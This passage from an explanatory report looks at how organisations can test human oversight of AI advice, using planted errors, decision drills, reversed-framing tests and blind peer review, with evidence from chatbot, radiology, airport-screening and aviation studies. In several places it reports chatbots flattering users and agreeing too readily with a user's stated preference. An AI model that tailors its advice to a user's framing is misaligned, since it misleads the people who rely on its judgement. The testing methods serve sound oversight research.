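Accuracy therefore rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 14 when it was wrong; Shaw and Nave round the fall to 15. These averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat window, nearly half of the total. When people consulted the chatbot, they followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

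The figure of about 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because more than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, and many of those people probably chose the same tempting answer that the chatbot gave. A comparison with the group without a chatbot gives a better estimate. Wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect when people did not consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did. People would probably have got about 46% of those puzzles right alone, so the advice turned roughly three in five of their would-be right answers into wrong ones. That is still a very poor result, and it is the figure to compare with a company's own because it includes only the errors that the advice caused.

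Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. Chatbot users rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Chatbot users' confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They did worse than people with no time limit, with or without the chatbot, but followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). The countdown in the pathologists' study did not clearly make them accept more wrong advice either.

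In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. This helped them a good deal:

| When people consulted the chatbot | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected it when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |

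They had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers. When the chatbot was wrong, they answered correctly 45.5% of the time, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to answer without it. Shaw and Nave tested money and feedback together, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

These percentages may not hold in a boardroom. The participants were members of the public and people recruited by a university laboratory, and they solved puzzles that had one right answer and needed no special knowledge. Many executives would know more about the subject of their decisions but would find the advice harder to check. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so feedback quickly showed that it was unreliable, whereas feedback on the pump company's system would mostly confirm its advice.

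The experiments also did not include a group that received the same wrong answers from a person. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw argues that AI differs from a human expert because it speaks confidently on every subject and shows few signs of doubt. According to the article, an expert's hesitations prompt the listener to question the advice. This is plausible, but it remains a guess until an experiment includes such a group.

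Shaw and Nave's method would be useful to a company whose executives consult chatbots. If the company supplies the chatbot, a tester can give it hidden instructions to plant errors in its answers. The wrong advice is then written in the chatbot's usual style, and executives still choose whether to consult it and what to ask. A tester can't do this with a chatbot on an executive's personal account.

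### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have planted errors in routine work for about 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes American plans to introduce threat image projection, in which software adds a false image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The Federal Aviation Administration hoped this would make security staff more diligent. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, British regulations provide for the system's use in screening cabin baggage, and the company has supported it for more than 20 years.

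*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) describes how threat image projection tests baggage screeners. The software occasionally projects a prerecorded gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener reports a threat or clears the bag, and the software immediately shows whether they caught or missed a projected threat. It also records each person's results. An archived US Transportation Security Administration page, *Threat Image Projection*, describes daily tests that the agency used to evaluate individual officers and plan their training. The agency sent new images to every airport as intelligence about threats changed. Officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker,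 Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

At the large European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. They would probably catch fewer real ones, because the software sometimes puts a weapon into a nearly empty bag, and a terrorist would avoid using such a bag. The detection rate was about ten percentage points lower when the researchers left out the simplest bags. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different kind of test, so it does not disprove the 88%, but it does show how much a score can depend on what the testers plant.

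### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Airports also introduced false weapons because real ones are so rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that imitated X-rays of baggage. Their miss rate was about four times as high when 1% of the images contained a tool as when 50% did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports the same problem among people trained for the job. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) describes a study of a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

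Evans and colleagues inserted mammograms showing cancer into radiologists' ordinary work, which raised the share showing cancer from about 0.3% to still only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half of the images, they missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work. The radiologists had the skill to find these cancers, but in ordinary work they usually did not expect to see one.

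A workshop in which half of the AI's recommendations are wrong would be quick to run, but it would only measure how well executives catch errors when errors are common. If rarity affected them as much as it affected the radiologists, a committee that missed 12% of the errors in the workshop would miss 30% in its ordinary work. A realistic test has to plant errors rarely, so it takes a long time to produce enough of them.

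Nearly all the evidence on rarity comes from image searches, so it is uncertain whether rarity has the same effect on people who read business proposals. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications and found that people searching for rare targets need more evidence before reporting one, but that their ability to distinguish targets from other objects does not reliably change. An executive who expects the AI to be right could well need more evidence, in the same way, before questioning a figure that looks slightly odd. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed the misses to wandering attention instead. If they are right, executives who decide a few large and varied cases should be less affected than people who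 look at hundreds of similar images.

Planted errors might also make people better at catching real ones. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. When the researchers added 50 test displays that always contained a T, and pointed out the T afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two different targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the test displays had contained it. The benefit seemed to come from an impression that the target was common rather than from the feedback. A committee that receives only planted arithmetic errors may therefore become better at catching arithmetic errors but no better at noticing a missing lease clause.

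Other evidence also suggests that the benefit is limited. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods tried to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also led people to report more targets that were not there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known test cases did not lead to more detections than having two people read every image. Planted errors are therefore better justified as a way to measure oversight than as a way to improve it.

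Feedback on every case can even do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned the right answer after each image, probably because nearly every answer confirmed that nothing was there. Shaw and Nave's participants benefited from feedback after every puzzle, but the chatbot they used was often wrong. A monthly report that the AI was right in 24 cases out of 25 might encourage the pump company's members to check less. The debriefing should focus on the errors and how a member could have found them.

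### How many errors a committee needs

Suppose the auditor plants five errors in one member's papers over a year and the member catches three. The observed catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%, so the member might miss most errors or almost none. If the member had caught 12 errors out of 20, the rate would also be 60%, and the interval would run from about 36% to 81%. That is still wide, but it rules out a catch rate of 90%.

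Comparing two members' scores is no more reliable. If the finance director and the head of sales each have a true catch rate of 60%, and each receives five planted errors, one will catch at least two more than the other about one time in three. A chief executive who praised one and sent the other for training would often be responding to luck. An airport can reasonably keep individual scores because its screeners check many bags, but an executive makes too few decisions for an individual score to be reliable. The company should pool the results and report one rate for the committee. A regulator should be equally cautious about a company that offers five planted errors as proof of effective oversight.

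Pooling works badly if all five members receive the same few errors. The auditor can avoid this by adding 20 old cases to the year's 100 live proposals and planting an error in the AI's advice on each old case, but only in one member's copy. Each member sees four planted errors in 120 proposals, which is close to the real error rate. For each old case, the other four members receive the AI's sound advice and serve as a comparison group. Members need to record their decisions before discussing a case, or somebody will soon notice that the copies differ.

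This design adds about a fifth to the members' reading, which is a lot to ask of an executive. It yields 20 planted errors a year, enough to distinguish a committee that catches nearly everything from one that catches half, but too few to show whether a training course worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the auditor would need about 80 planted errors before the course and another 80 after it, which would take eight years. A group with five similar committees could pool their results and finish in under two years. If those committees caught 60 errors out of 100 in one year, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be about 50% to 70%.

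If one member misses all four errors while the others catch nearly all of theirs, the auditor has reason to look at how that member works, but not enough evidence to judge them. Someone who catches 60% of errors on average will miss all four in about one in 40 tests.

### Asking the question both ways

A reversed-question test covers a case that planted errors miss, in which an executive gets bad advice by asking a leading question. The tester asks the AI the same question twice, once as if the company favoured the proposal and once as if it opposed it, and then checks whether the executive notices that the advice changes to match the framing.

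There is good reason to expect that chatbots will sometimes agree too readily with users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The UK AI Security Institute also found that chatbots agree more readily with users who state a claim. People may notice the flattery without becoming more careful. Maier and colleagues' participants noticed it but still rated the chatbots as more trustworthy than human advisers.

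At the pump company, the tester could take a question the chief executive is about to ask the AI about a warehouse lease and write two versions of it. One begins "We are keen to sign this lease" and the other "We are inclined to turn this lease down". Everything else is identical, including the attached papers. The opening must state only a preference, with no information that bears on the decision. If the second version mentioned that the main customer was leaving, the AI would be right to change its advice.

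The tester should put each version into a new conversation, with memory of earlier ones switched off, and run it several times because a chatbot can answer the same question differently. Suppose the AI recommends signing in all five runs of the favourable version and in only one of five runs of the unfavourable version. If the framing made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. A neutral version, which asks only whether the company should sign, gives the tester a baseline for both.

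That measures the AI, so the tester must next test the leader. The chief executive receives one of the answers to the version that matches his own preference, and writes down what he would decide and how far the advice supports it. Before showing him the other answers, the tester records whether he asks for the opposite case or remarks that the AI may simply be agreeing with him. A leader who treats the AI's agreement as independent support for his view fails the test, even if signing the lease turns out well.

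This test does not need a known right answer, so a company can use it on decisions where it cannot plant errors, such as whether to close a loss-making factory. It also needs no false information. But it detects little besides flattery, because advice that stays the same under both framings may still be wrong if the AI makes the same mistake each time.

### Deception, trust and realistic errors

Executives may resent being deceived by planted errors. The hospital asked the radiologists for their consent before the study but did not tell them which cases were planted. A company can similarly announce that it will plant errors during the year without saying when. Announcing each test would avoid deception altogether, but people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. The chair of the board's audit committee should authorise the tests, because a chief executive who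 approves each planted error cannot also be tested.

Participants can also repeat false information outside the test. A false gun on an X-ray screen does little damage because the software reveals it within seconds, but a committee member who believes that a customer has signed for four more years might tell a banker the same afternoon. Disguised old cases reduce this risk because the customer in the papers does not exist, and the auditor can shorten the time between sending out the papers and revealing the error. She should never plant an error in a live proposal with a deadline, and the payment system should reject any attempt to spend money on a test case.

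Members who know about planted errors may also stop trusting sound advice. Shaw and Nave's third experiment is mildly reassuring, because people with incentives and feedback followed right answers more often. But they had not heard that anyone was planting errors, and the bursts of frequent targets in the search experiments did increase false alarms. Even a small loss of trust could cancel the benefit of the tests. Suppose the tests raise the committee's catch rate from half to three-quarters of the AI's four real errors a year, so that it avoids one more bad decision. If members also wrongly reject one more of the 96 sound recommendations, and the two mistakes cost the same, the company gains nothing. This is another reason to record how members respond to sound cases before and after the tests begin.

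People may also learn to spot the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some airport screeners report catching false weapons because the images look artificial. The most useful clue was a weapon lying at an odd angle to everything around it, which happened in about one image in six. By their estimate, this clue raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point. In an earlier study, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 34% of the projected images as having a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, and 65% when the weapon appeared among loose items in a tray.

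Altered business advice could be easier to spot, because its style may change or a forecast may no longer match the reasons below it. To keep the style and arithmetic consistent, the tester can instruct the AI to assume the false contract date and write the wrong advice itself. Before using the cases, she can give a colleague outside the committee ten altered and ten unaltered pieces of advice, without the supporting papers, and ask which are false. Someone who is guessing will get about ten right. If the colleague gets 15 or more right, the tester should rewrite the altered pieces.

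Planted errors may look authentic but still be the wrong kind. People who invent errors tend to choose ones that are easy to describe, such as a wrong date, whereas a good AI system's errors tend to look reasonable. A committee that catches every wrong date could still miss bad assumptions. The best source of planted errors is therefore the AI system's own past mistakes. The pump company can collect recommendations that turned out to contain an error, check that the papers available at the time contradicted them, and reuse them with the details disguised. When it replaces the system, it should start a new collection, because the new system will probably make different mistakes.

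## Decision drills

A decision drill is an announced rehearsal in which people decide without AI, or with AI that they know may be failing. It shows what people can do when they are trying, whereas planted errors show what they do when they have no particular reason for suspicion. The results can differ a great deal. For example, the hospital radiologists missed far fewer of the inserted cancers when they read the test cases in one sitting.

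Drills differ from training, which teaches people, and from warning labels, which only inform them that the AI can be wrong. In a drill, people make decisions that someone then marks. They may learn from this, but the main product is a record of how well they decided.

### Three kinds of drill

In an unaided drill, people decide old cases without AI. The results show whether they can still judge such cases themselves and provide a "no advice" baseline to compare with the results of a planted-error test.

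In a faulty-AI drill, participants receive AI advice, knowing that some of it may contain errors. They must find each error and explain what contradicts it. Some of the advice should be sound, or participants will learn to reject everything. If the pump company's committee members cannot find a false contract date even when looking for mistakes, reminding them to be careful will not help. They may lack the time, documents or knowledge to check.

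In an outage drill, the AI becomes unavailable and the group still has to decide by a deadline. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes that pilots normally have to fly by hand when the automation fails. A company may find that its executives can judge a proposal well but nobody can get the sales data, because it now goes straight to the AI system. An unaided drill would not reveal this, because the organiser hands out complete files.

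None of these drills can measure everyday vigilance, because the participants know they are being watched. A committee that finds every error in a faulty-AI drill may still approve the AI's recommendations without reading them the following week. A poor result is more informative than a good one, since people who fail while concentrating are unlikely to do better in routine work.

### Whether doctors lose skill when they use AI

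One reason to hold unaided drills is that people may lose a skill when AI does the work for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced an AI system for detecting growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

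In the three months before the centres had the AI system, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Once it arrived, it was switched on some days and off on others, at random. On the days without it, doctors found an adenoma in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

Something other than AI may still have caused the fall. The study was observational and used past records, and choosing AI days at random does not make the later months comparable with the earlier ones. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to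 take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. If doctors worked faster to clear the lists, they would have found fewer adenomas, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

Other results in the study also raise doubts. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, although doctors might have been missing mainly small growths. On the days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the earlier rate without it. Either the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

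Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues use much the same argument to dismiss the idea that the doctors' abilities had changed for unrelated reasons. They suggest that working with AI made doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. That would be a change of habit, which a drill could easily miss because people concentrate during drills.

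In a letter to the journal about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI may shift effort from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, also recommends periodic practice without AI. In a published reply to the letter, the Polish researchers called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

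A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
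| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. The trial conflicts with the Polish study less directly than it may seem to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced doctors' results are also compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

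*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal editorial, describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, of more than 4,700 colonoscopies at one centre over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved. Some of the researchers had developed the AI system, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway. In July and August 2026, the literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

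The evidence is firmer that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor raised their practice grades by 48%, but they did 17% worse than other students in an exam without it. In a smaller randomised study, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, and those who had AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for the others. The review notes that part of such a drop may come from losing the tool suddenly. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help also did worse once it was gone, though this may be because weaker solvers ask for more help.

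These results suggest that companies should pay most attention to managers who have only ever judged proposals with AI. A finance director with 30 years' experience may be out of practice, but a new committee member may never have learned to build a forecast.

### What pilots remember

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because pilots spend much of each flight supervising an autopilot. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument reading and manual control skills were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step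 and recognising that an instrument had failed.

The altitude errors illustrate the difference. When pilots flew by hand along a route already programmed into the flight computer, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases during arrival, by about 730 feet on average. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, they strayed that far in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. There were few such errors, but being off by thousands of feet suggests that the pilot had lost track of the plan rather than handled the aircraft clumsily. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

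All 16 pilots said they had learned conventional navigation thoroughly, and none had practised it recently. The researchers could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost, because they had not tested them earlier in their careers. However, the pattern matches a 1971 experiment they describe, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots' hand skills survived well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly. Judging an investment is almost entirely mental work, so that skill probably also fades without practice.

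How pilots supervise the automation may matter as much as how often they switch it off. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had wandered from the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% with the autopilot and its guidance display off. Pilots whose minds wandered more while using automation also did worse on the thinking tasks. Airlines expect crews to check the flight computer's work, for example by making their own rough calculation of where the descent should begin. Committee members could get similar practice by making their own rough forecast for each proposal.

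Aviation regulators encourage manual flying but leave much of the detail to airlines and pilots. *Manual Flight Operations*, issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2013, reported an increase in manual handling errors and asked airlines to promote flying by hand when appropriate. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) adds that airlines should assess the skill in training and let pilots practise on ordinary flights when conditions permit, sometimes for an entire flight. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have a scientific basis. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more cautious about extensive manual flying with passengers, and asks airlines to monitor flight data for loss of precision. An unaided drill on old proposals is like practising in a simulator, because nobody loses money if the answer is wrong.

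### Whether warnings are enough

A warning takes much less effort than a drill. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a warning protects people from wrong AI advice. Participants sorted images of fictitious tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. An AI system advised them on 60 images and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same nearly even mix of dark and light cells. Participants then sorted 25 more images without AI.

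In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers' description of the system seemed to affect how often students made errors on images where it misled them. The error rate was 13% for students who read that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, 20% for those who read that 80% were correct, and 29% for those who read neither. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced this error rate from about 30% to 17%.

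The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that never received AI advice:

| | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on similar images after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |
| AI with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI without a warning | 35% | 24% |

This time the warning made almost no difference while people had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected their later judgement, because people who had read it did not differ significantly from those who had never used the AI. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the evidence for lasting protection is weak.

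More than 80% of the people who received advice in this experiment said they had noticed errors in it. On average they put the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They could also do the task themselves, since people working alone rarely got these images wrong, yet they still followed much of the bad advice. People can know that an AI makes mistakes without knowing which recommendations are wrong. This may also be why AI training did not fully protect the Pakistani physicians.

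A faulty-AI drill goes further than a warning because people have to find a particular mistake. That seems likely to help them more, but none of these experiments tested it. There is also very little information about companies that hold such drills. An economic analyst's opinion column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that some organisations give managers realistic scenarios with deliberate AI errors. Loan officers may receive a misleading risk recommendation, clinicians a false alarm and HR managers a biased shortlist. They must identify the problem, justify their response and document their reasoning. The column does not name any of these organisations or say how many managers found the errors. It is evidence that people are discussing the idea, but not that the practice is common or effective.

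### A drill for the investment committee

The pump company's head of internal audit could combine all three kinds of drill in a half-day session for the five committee members, with the date and format announced a month ahead:

| Part | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Each member judges six old proposals alone | 2 hours |
| Faulty AI | Each member checks the AI's advice on three old proposals, knowing that some of it may be wrong | 1 hour |
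| Outage | The committee decides one proposal together after losing access to the AI | 40 minutes |
| Debriefing | The auditor explains the errors and what the committee lacked during the outage | 20 minutes |

**Choosing cases.** The auditor can use disguised proposals from the sister company, as she would for planted errors. She should choose them by a fixed rule, such as every fifth project completed in the past five years, because the projects that people remember tend to be the disasters. She also runs the AI on the unaided cases beforehand, for comparison. It must not have access to the projects' results, or its forecasts will look better than they would have been at the time.

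A time limit of twenty minutes a case is reasonable if members normally spend about that long on a file. With a much tighter limit, the drill would mainly measure reading speed. In the outage part, the deadline should imitate a real one, such as a supplier's quotation that expires at noon. Members should also have to find the sales and cost figures themselves.

**Scoring.** In the unaided part, each member approves or rejects the proposal and forecasts its yearly return, which the auditor compares with the actual return. The finance director's results might look like this:

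| Proposal | Actual return | Her forecast | AI's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machining line | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| Warehouse | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Paint shop | 15% | 10% | 13% |
| Packing robot | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| Test rig | 4% | 9% | 6% |
| Furnace | 12% | 8% | 11% |
| Average error | – | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |

Although the AI was more accurate overall, her own estimate would have been a useful check on its forecast for the machining line, where she was off by three points and the AI by eight.

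One drill cannot show whether a committee member's skill is fading. Even if her typical error stayed at four points, her average errors in two drills of six cases would differ by two points or more about a quarter of the time by chance. The second set of cases might also be harder, so the auditor can prepare two sets of six. Three members take the first set in spring and the second in autumn, and the other two take them in the opposite order. The auditor has to give out these results privately, so that nobody learns the answers to cases they have yet to judge. She should look for a trend across the whole committee over several years, not a change in one person's score.

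In the faulty-AI part, a member earns one point for identifying a false statement and another for finding the page that contradicts it. Members lose a point for each true statement they call false. In the outage part, the auditor records whether the committee met the deadline and which information it could not obtain.

No study has established how often executives need decision drills, and the FAA's advice against unscientific quotas applies here too. Since pilots' thinking skills deteriorated within four months of stopping practice, twice a year is a defensible starting point. If the results stay steady for two or three years, the company could switch to once a year.

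Two drill sessions a year cost £11,600 if an executive's hour costs £200 and an auditor's £60. The sessions take 40 hours of executives' time, and auditors spend another 60 hours preparing 20 old proposals, at three hours each. Twelve of the proposals are for the unaided part, six for the faulty-AI part and two for the outage part. The £11,600 is much less than the cost of one failed machining line, but nobody has yet shown that drills prevent such failures. If the company has to cut costs, it should keep the outage part, which takes 40 minutes, works with proposals whose outcomes are unknown and can expose a missing data source that the company can fix the same week.

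## Peer review and independent challenge

Planted errors and drills need old or invented cases, because the tester has to know the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer to a live proposal, so the best available check is often another person's judgement. A colleague can catch an error before the company spends any money, but will probably miss it if they start from the same AI advice as the person they are checking.

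### What makes a review independent

A review is independent if the reviewer has seen neither the AI's advice nor the first decision, and does not answer to the person who made that decision.

Suppose the pump company's AI writes that the main customer's contract has four years left, although the contract in the papers expires in ten months. The head of operations supports the machining line and asks the head of engineering for a second view. To save her time, he sends her only the AI's one-page summary. She checks whether the forecast return follows from the sales figures, and it does, because the AI worked out both from the same wrong date. Both of them sign the file without having opened the contract.

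She might instead ignore the summary and run the papers through the same AI system herself. If the system misread the date once, it will probably misread it again, and she will get the same opinion in slightly different words. A different company's model would help only if it made different mistakes, which the pump company could check using old proposals.

The first decision can also anchor a reviewer, just as an AI forecast can. The reporting line matters because people hesitate to contradict whoever sets their pay. Four of the five committee members work for the chief executive, so they cannot independently review his decisions. That job needs a non-executive director or an outsider. Maria Park's warning at Krafton was sound, but she was not independent because she worked for the man she warned.

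A standard formula from statistics gives an idea of how much shared advice costs. If each of *n* people has a typical forecasting error of *s*, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of their average is:

typical error of the average = *s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Suppose each of the five members is typically wrong by four percentage points. If their errors were unrelated, their average would typically be wrong by only 1.8 points. But the members read the same papers and work in the same industry, so their errors would be correlated even without AI. At a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be wrong by about 2.7 points. If they have all read the same AI forecast and the correlation rises to 0.8, the typical error of the average is 3.7 points, hardly better than one member alone.

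Independent reviewers can still discuss a decision, and discussion helped the peer groups in the Nvidia experiment. But reviewers should write down their own views first, or the first person to speak may anchor everyone else.

### The blind second opinion

A blind second opinion is a colleague's judgement of the same case, made without seeing the AI advice or the first decision. The head of internal audit could select every proposal above a set value and a random sample of the rest. If she selected only proposals that looked doubtful, she would miss errors that look reasonable. She would remove the AI's page and any sign of the committee's view, then send the remaining papers to a manager at the sister company. He would write down a decision, a forecast and his reasons. If he and the committee disagreed, they would explain their reasons to each other and look for the fact in the papers on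 which they differ.

A disagreement does not show that the AI was wrong. Suppose the reviewer, working alone, is right about 70% of proposals, the AI is right about 96%, and their errors are unrelated. Over 100 proposals, the results would be roughly as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 96 | 4 |
| Reviewer disagrees with the AI | 29 | 3 |
| Reviewer agrees with the AI | 67 | 1 |

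A committee that always sided with the reviewer would avoid three errors and make 29 new ones. The review still helps the committee decide which proposals to check more closely, because the AI is wrong in about one in 11 of the disagreements but only about one in 57 of the agreements. With the company's old system, which was wrong on 20 proposals, the AI would be wrong in more than a third of the disagreements.

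Reviewing all 100 proposals at 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours a year, plus the time to settle about 32 disagreements. The company may find it harder to recruit a reviewer who knows the business well enough and doesn't answer to anyone on the committee.

### The noise audit

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between people who judge the same case. In their book *Noise* (2021), they describe an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters separately set premiums for the same fictitious customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

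To see how AI advice affects this variation, a company can run the audit with and without it. The pump company's auditor could give a dozen disguised old proposals to the five committee members and five managers from the sister company. Half of the participants would judge the first six cases without AI advice and the other six with it. The rest would have the advice for the first six cases only. Nobody would discuss a case until everyone had finished.

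AI advice will probably bring the answers closer together, which an audit of noise alone would count as an improvement. These invented forecasts for the machining line, which went on to return 6%, show why that could be a mistake:

| | Five forecasts | Average | Typical distance from the average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4%, 7%, 8%, 11%, 15% | 9.0% | 3.7 points | 4.8 points |
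| With AI advice of 14% | 11%, 12%, 12%, 13%, 14% | 12.4% | 1.0 point | 6.5 points |

The forecasts with AI advice agree much more closely but are less accurate. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain this with a formula in which average squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Bias is the distance between the average forecast and the truth. Here AI advice cut the noise from 3.7 points to 1.0 but raised the bias from 3.0 points to 6.4.

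When the AI's forecast is good, it helps if people's forecasts draw together around it. The auditor therefore needs cases with known outcomes, including some that the AI got wrong. If the forecasts draw together just as much around the AI's bad advice as around its good advice, people are probably adopting its figures without judging them.

### Devil's advocates and premortems

A devil's advocate is someone the group appoints to argue against a proposal, whatever they privately think. At the pump company, the chair could give the role to a different member for each large proposal. That member would receive the papers a week early, without the AI's advice, and present the case against it before anyone else speaks.

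In 1990, the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people generally decided better after hearing a devil's advocate than after receiving an expert's recommendation that nobody had criticised. Committee members who read an AI's recommendation are in much the same position as the people who received the uncriticised expert recommendation.

Challenge seems to work better when the critic believes what they are arguing. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article adapted from a book by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, describes an experiment about how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also preferred a low award. In some groups, another member argued for a high one. Some participants believed that this was the dissenter's real opinion, and others knew that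 the experimenter had asked the dissenter to take that position. The arguments were identical because the researchers had written them in advance.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to find more reasons for the view they already held. In a second experiment, they counted and rated the solutions that groups produced, and varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissenters outperformed the advocate in every version. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that one person who challenges a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even if that person is wrong.

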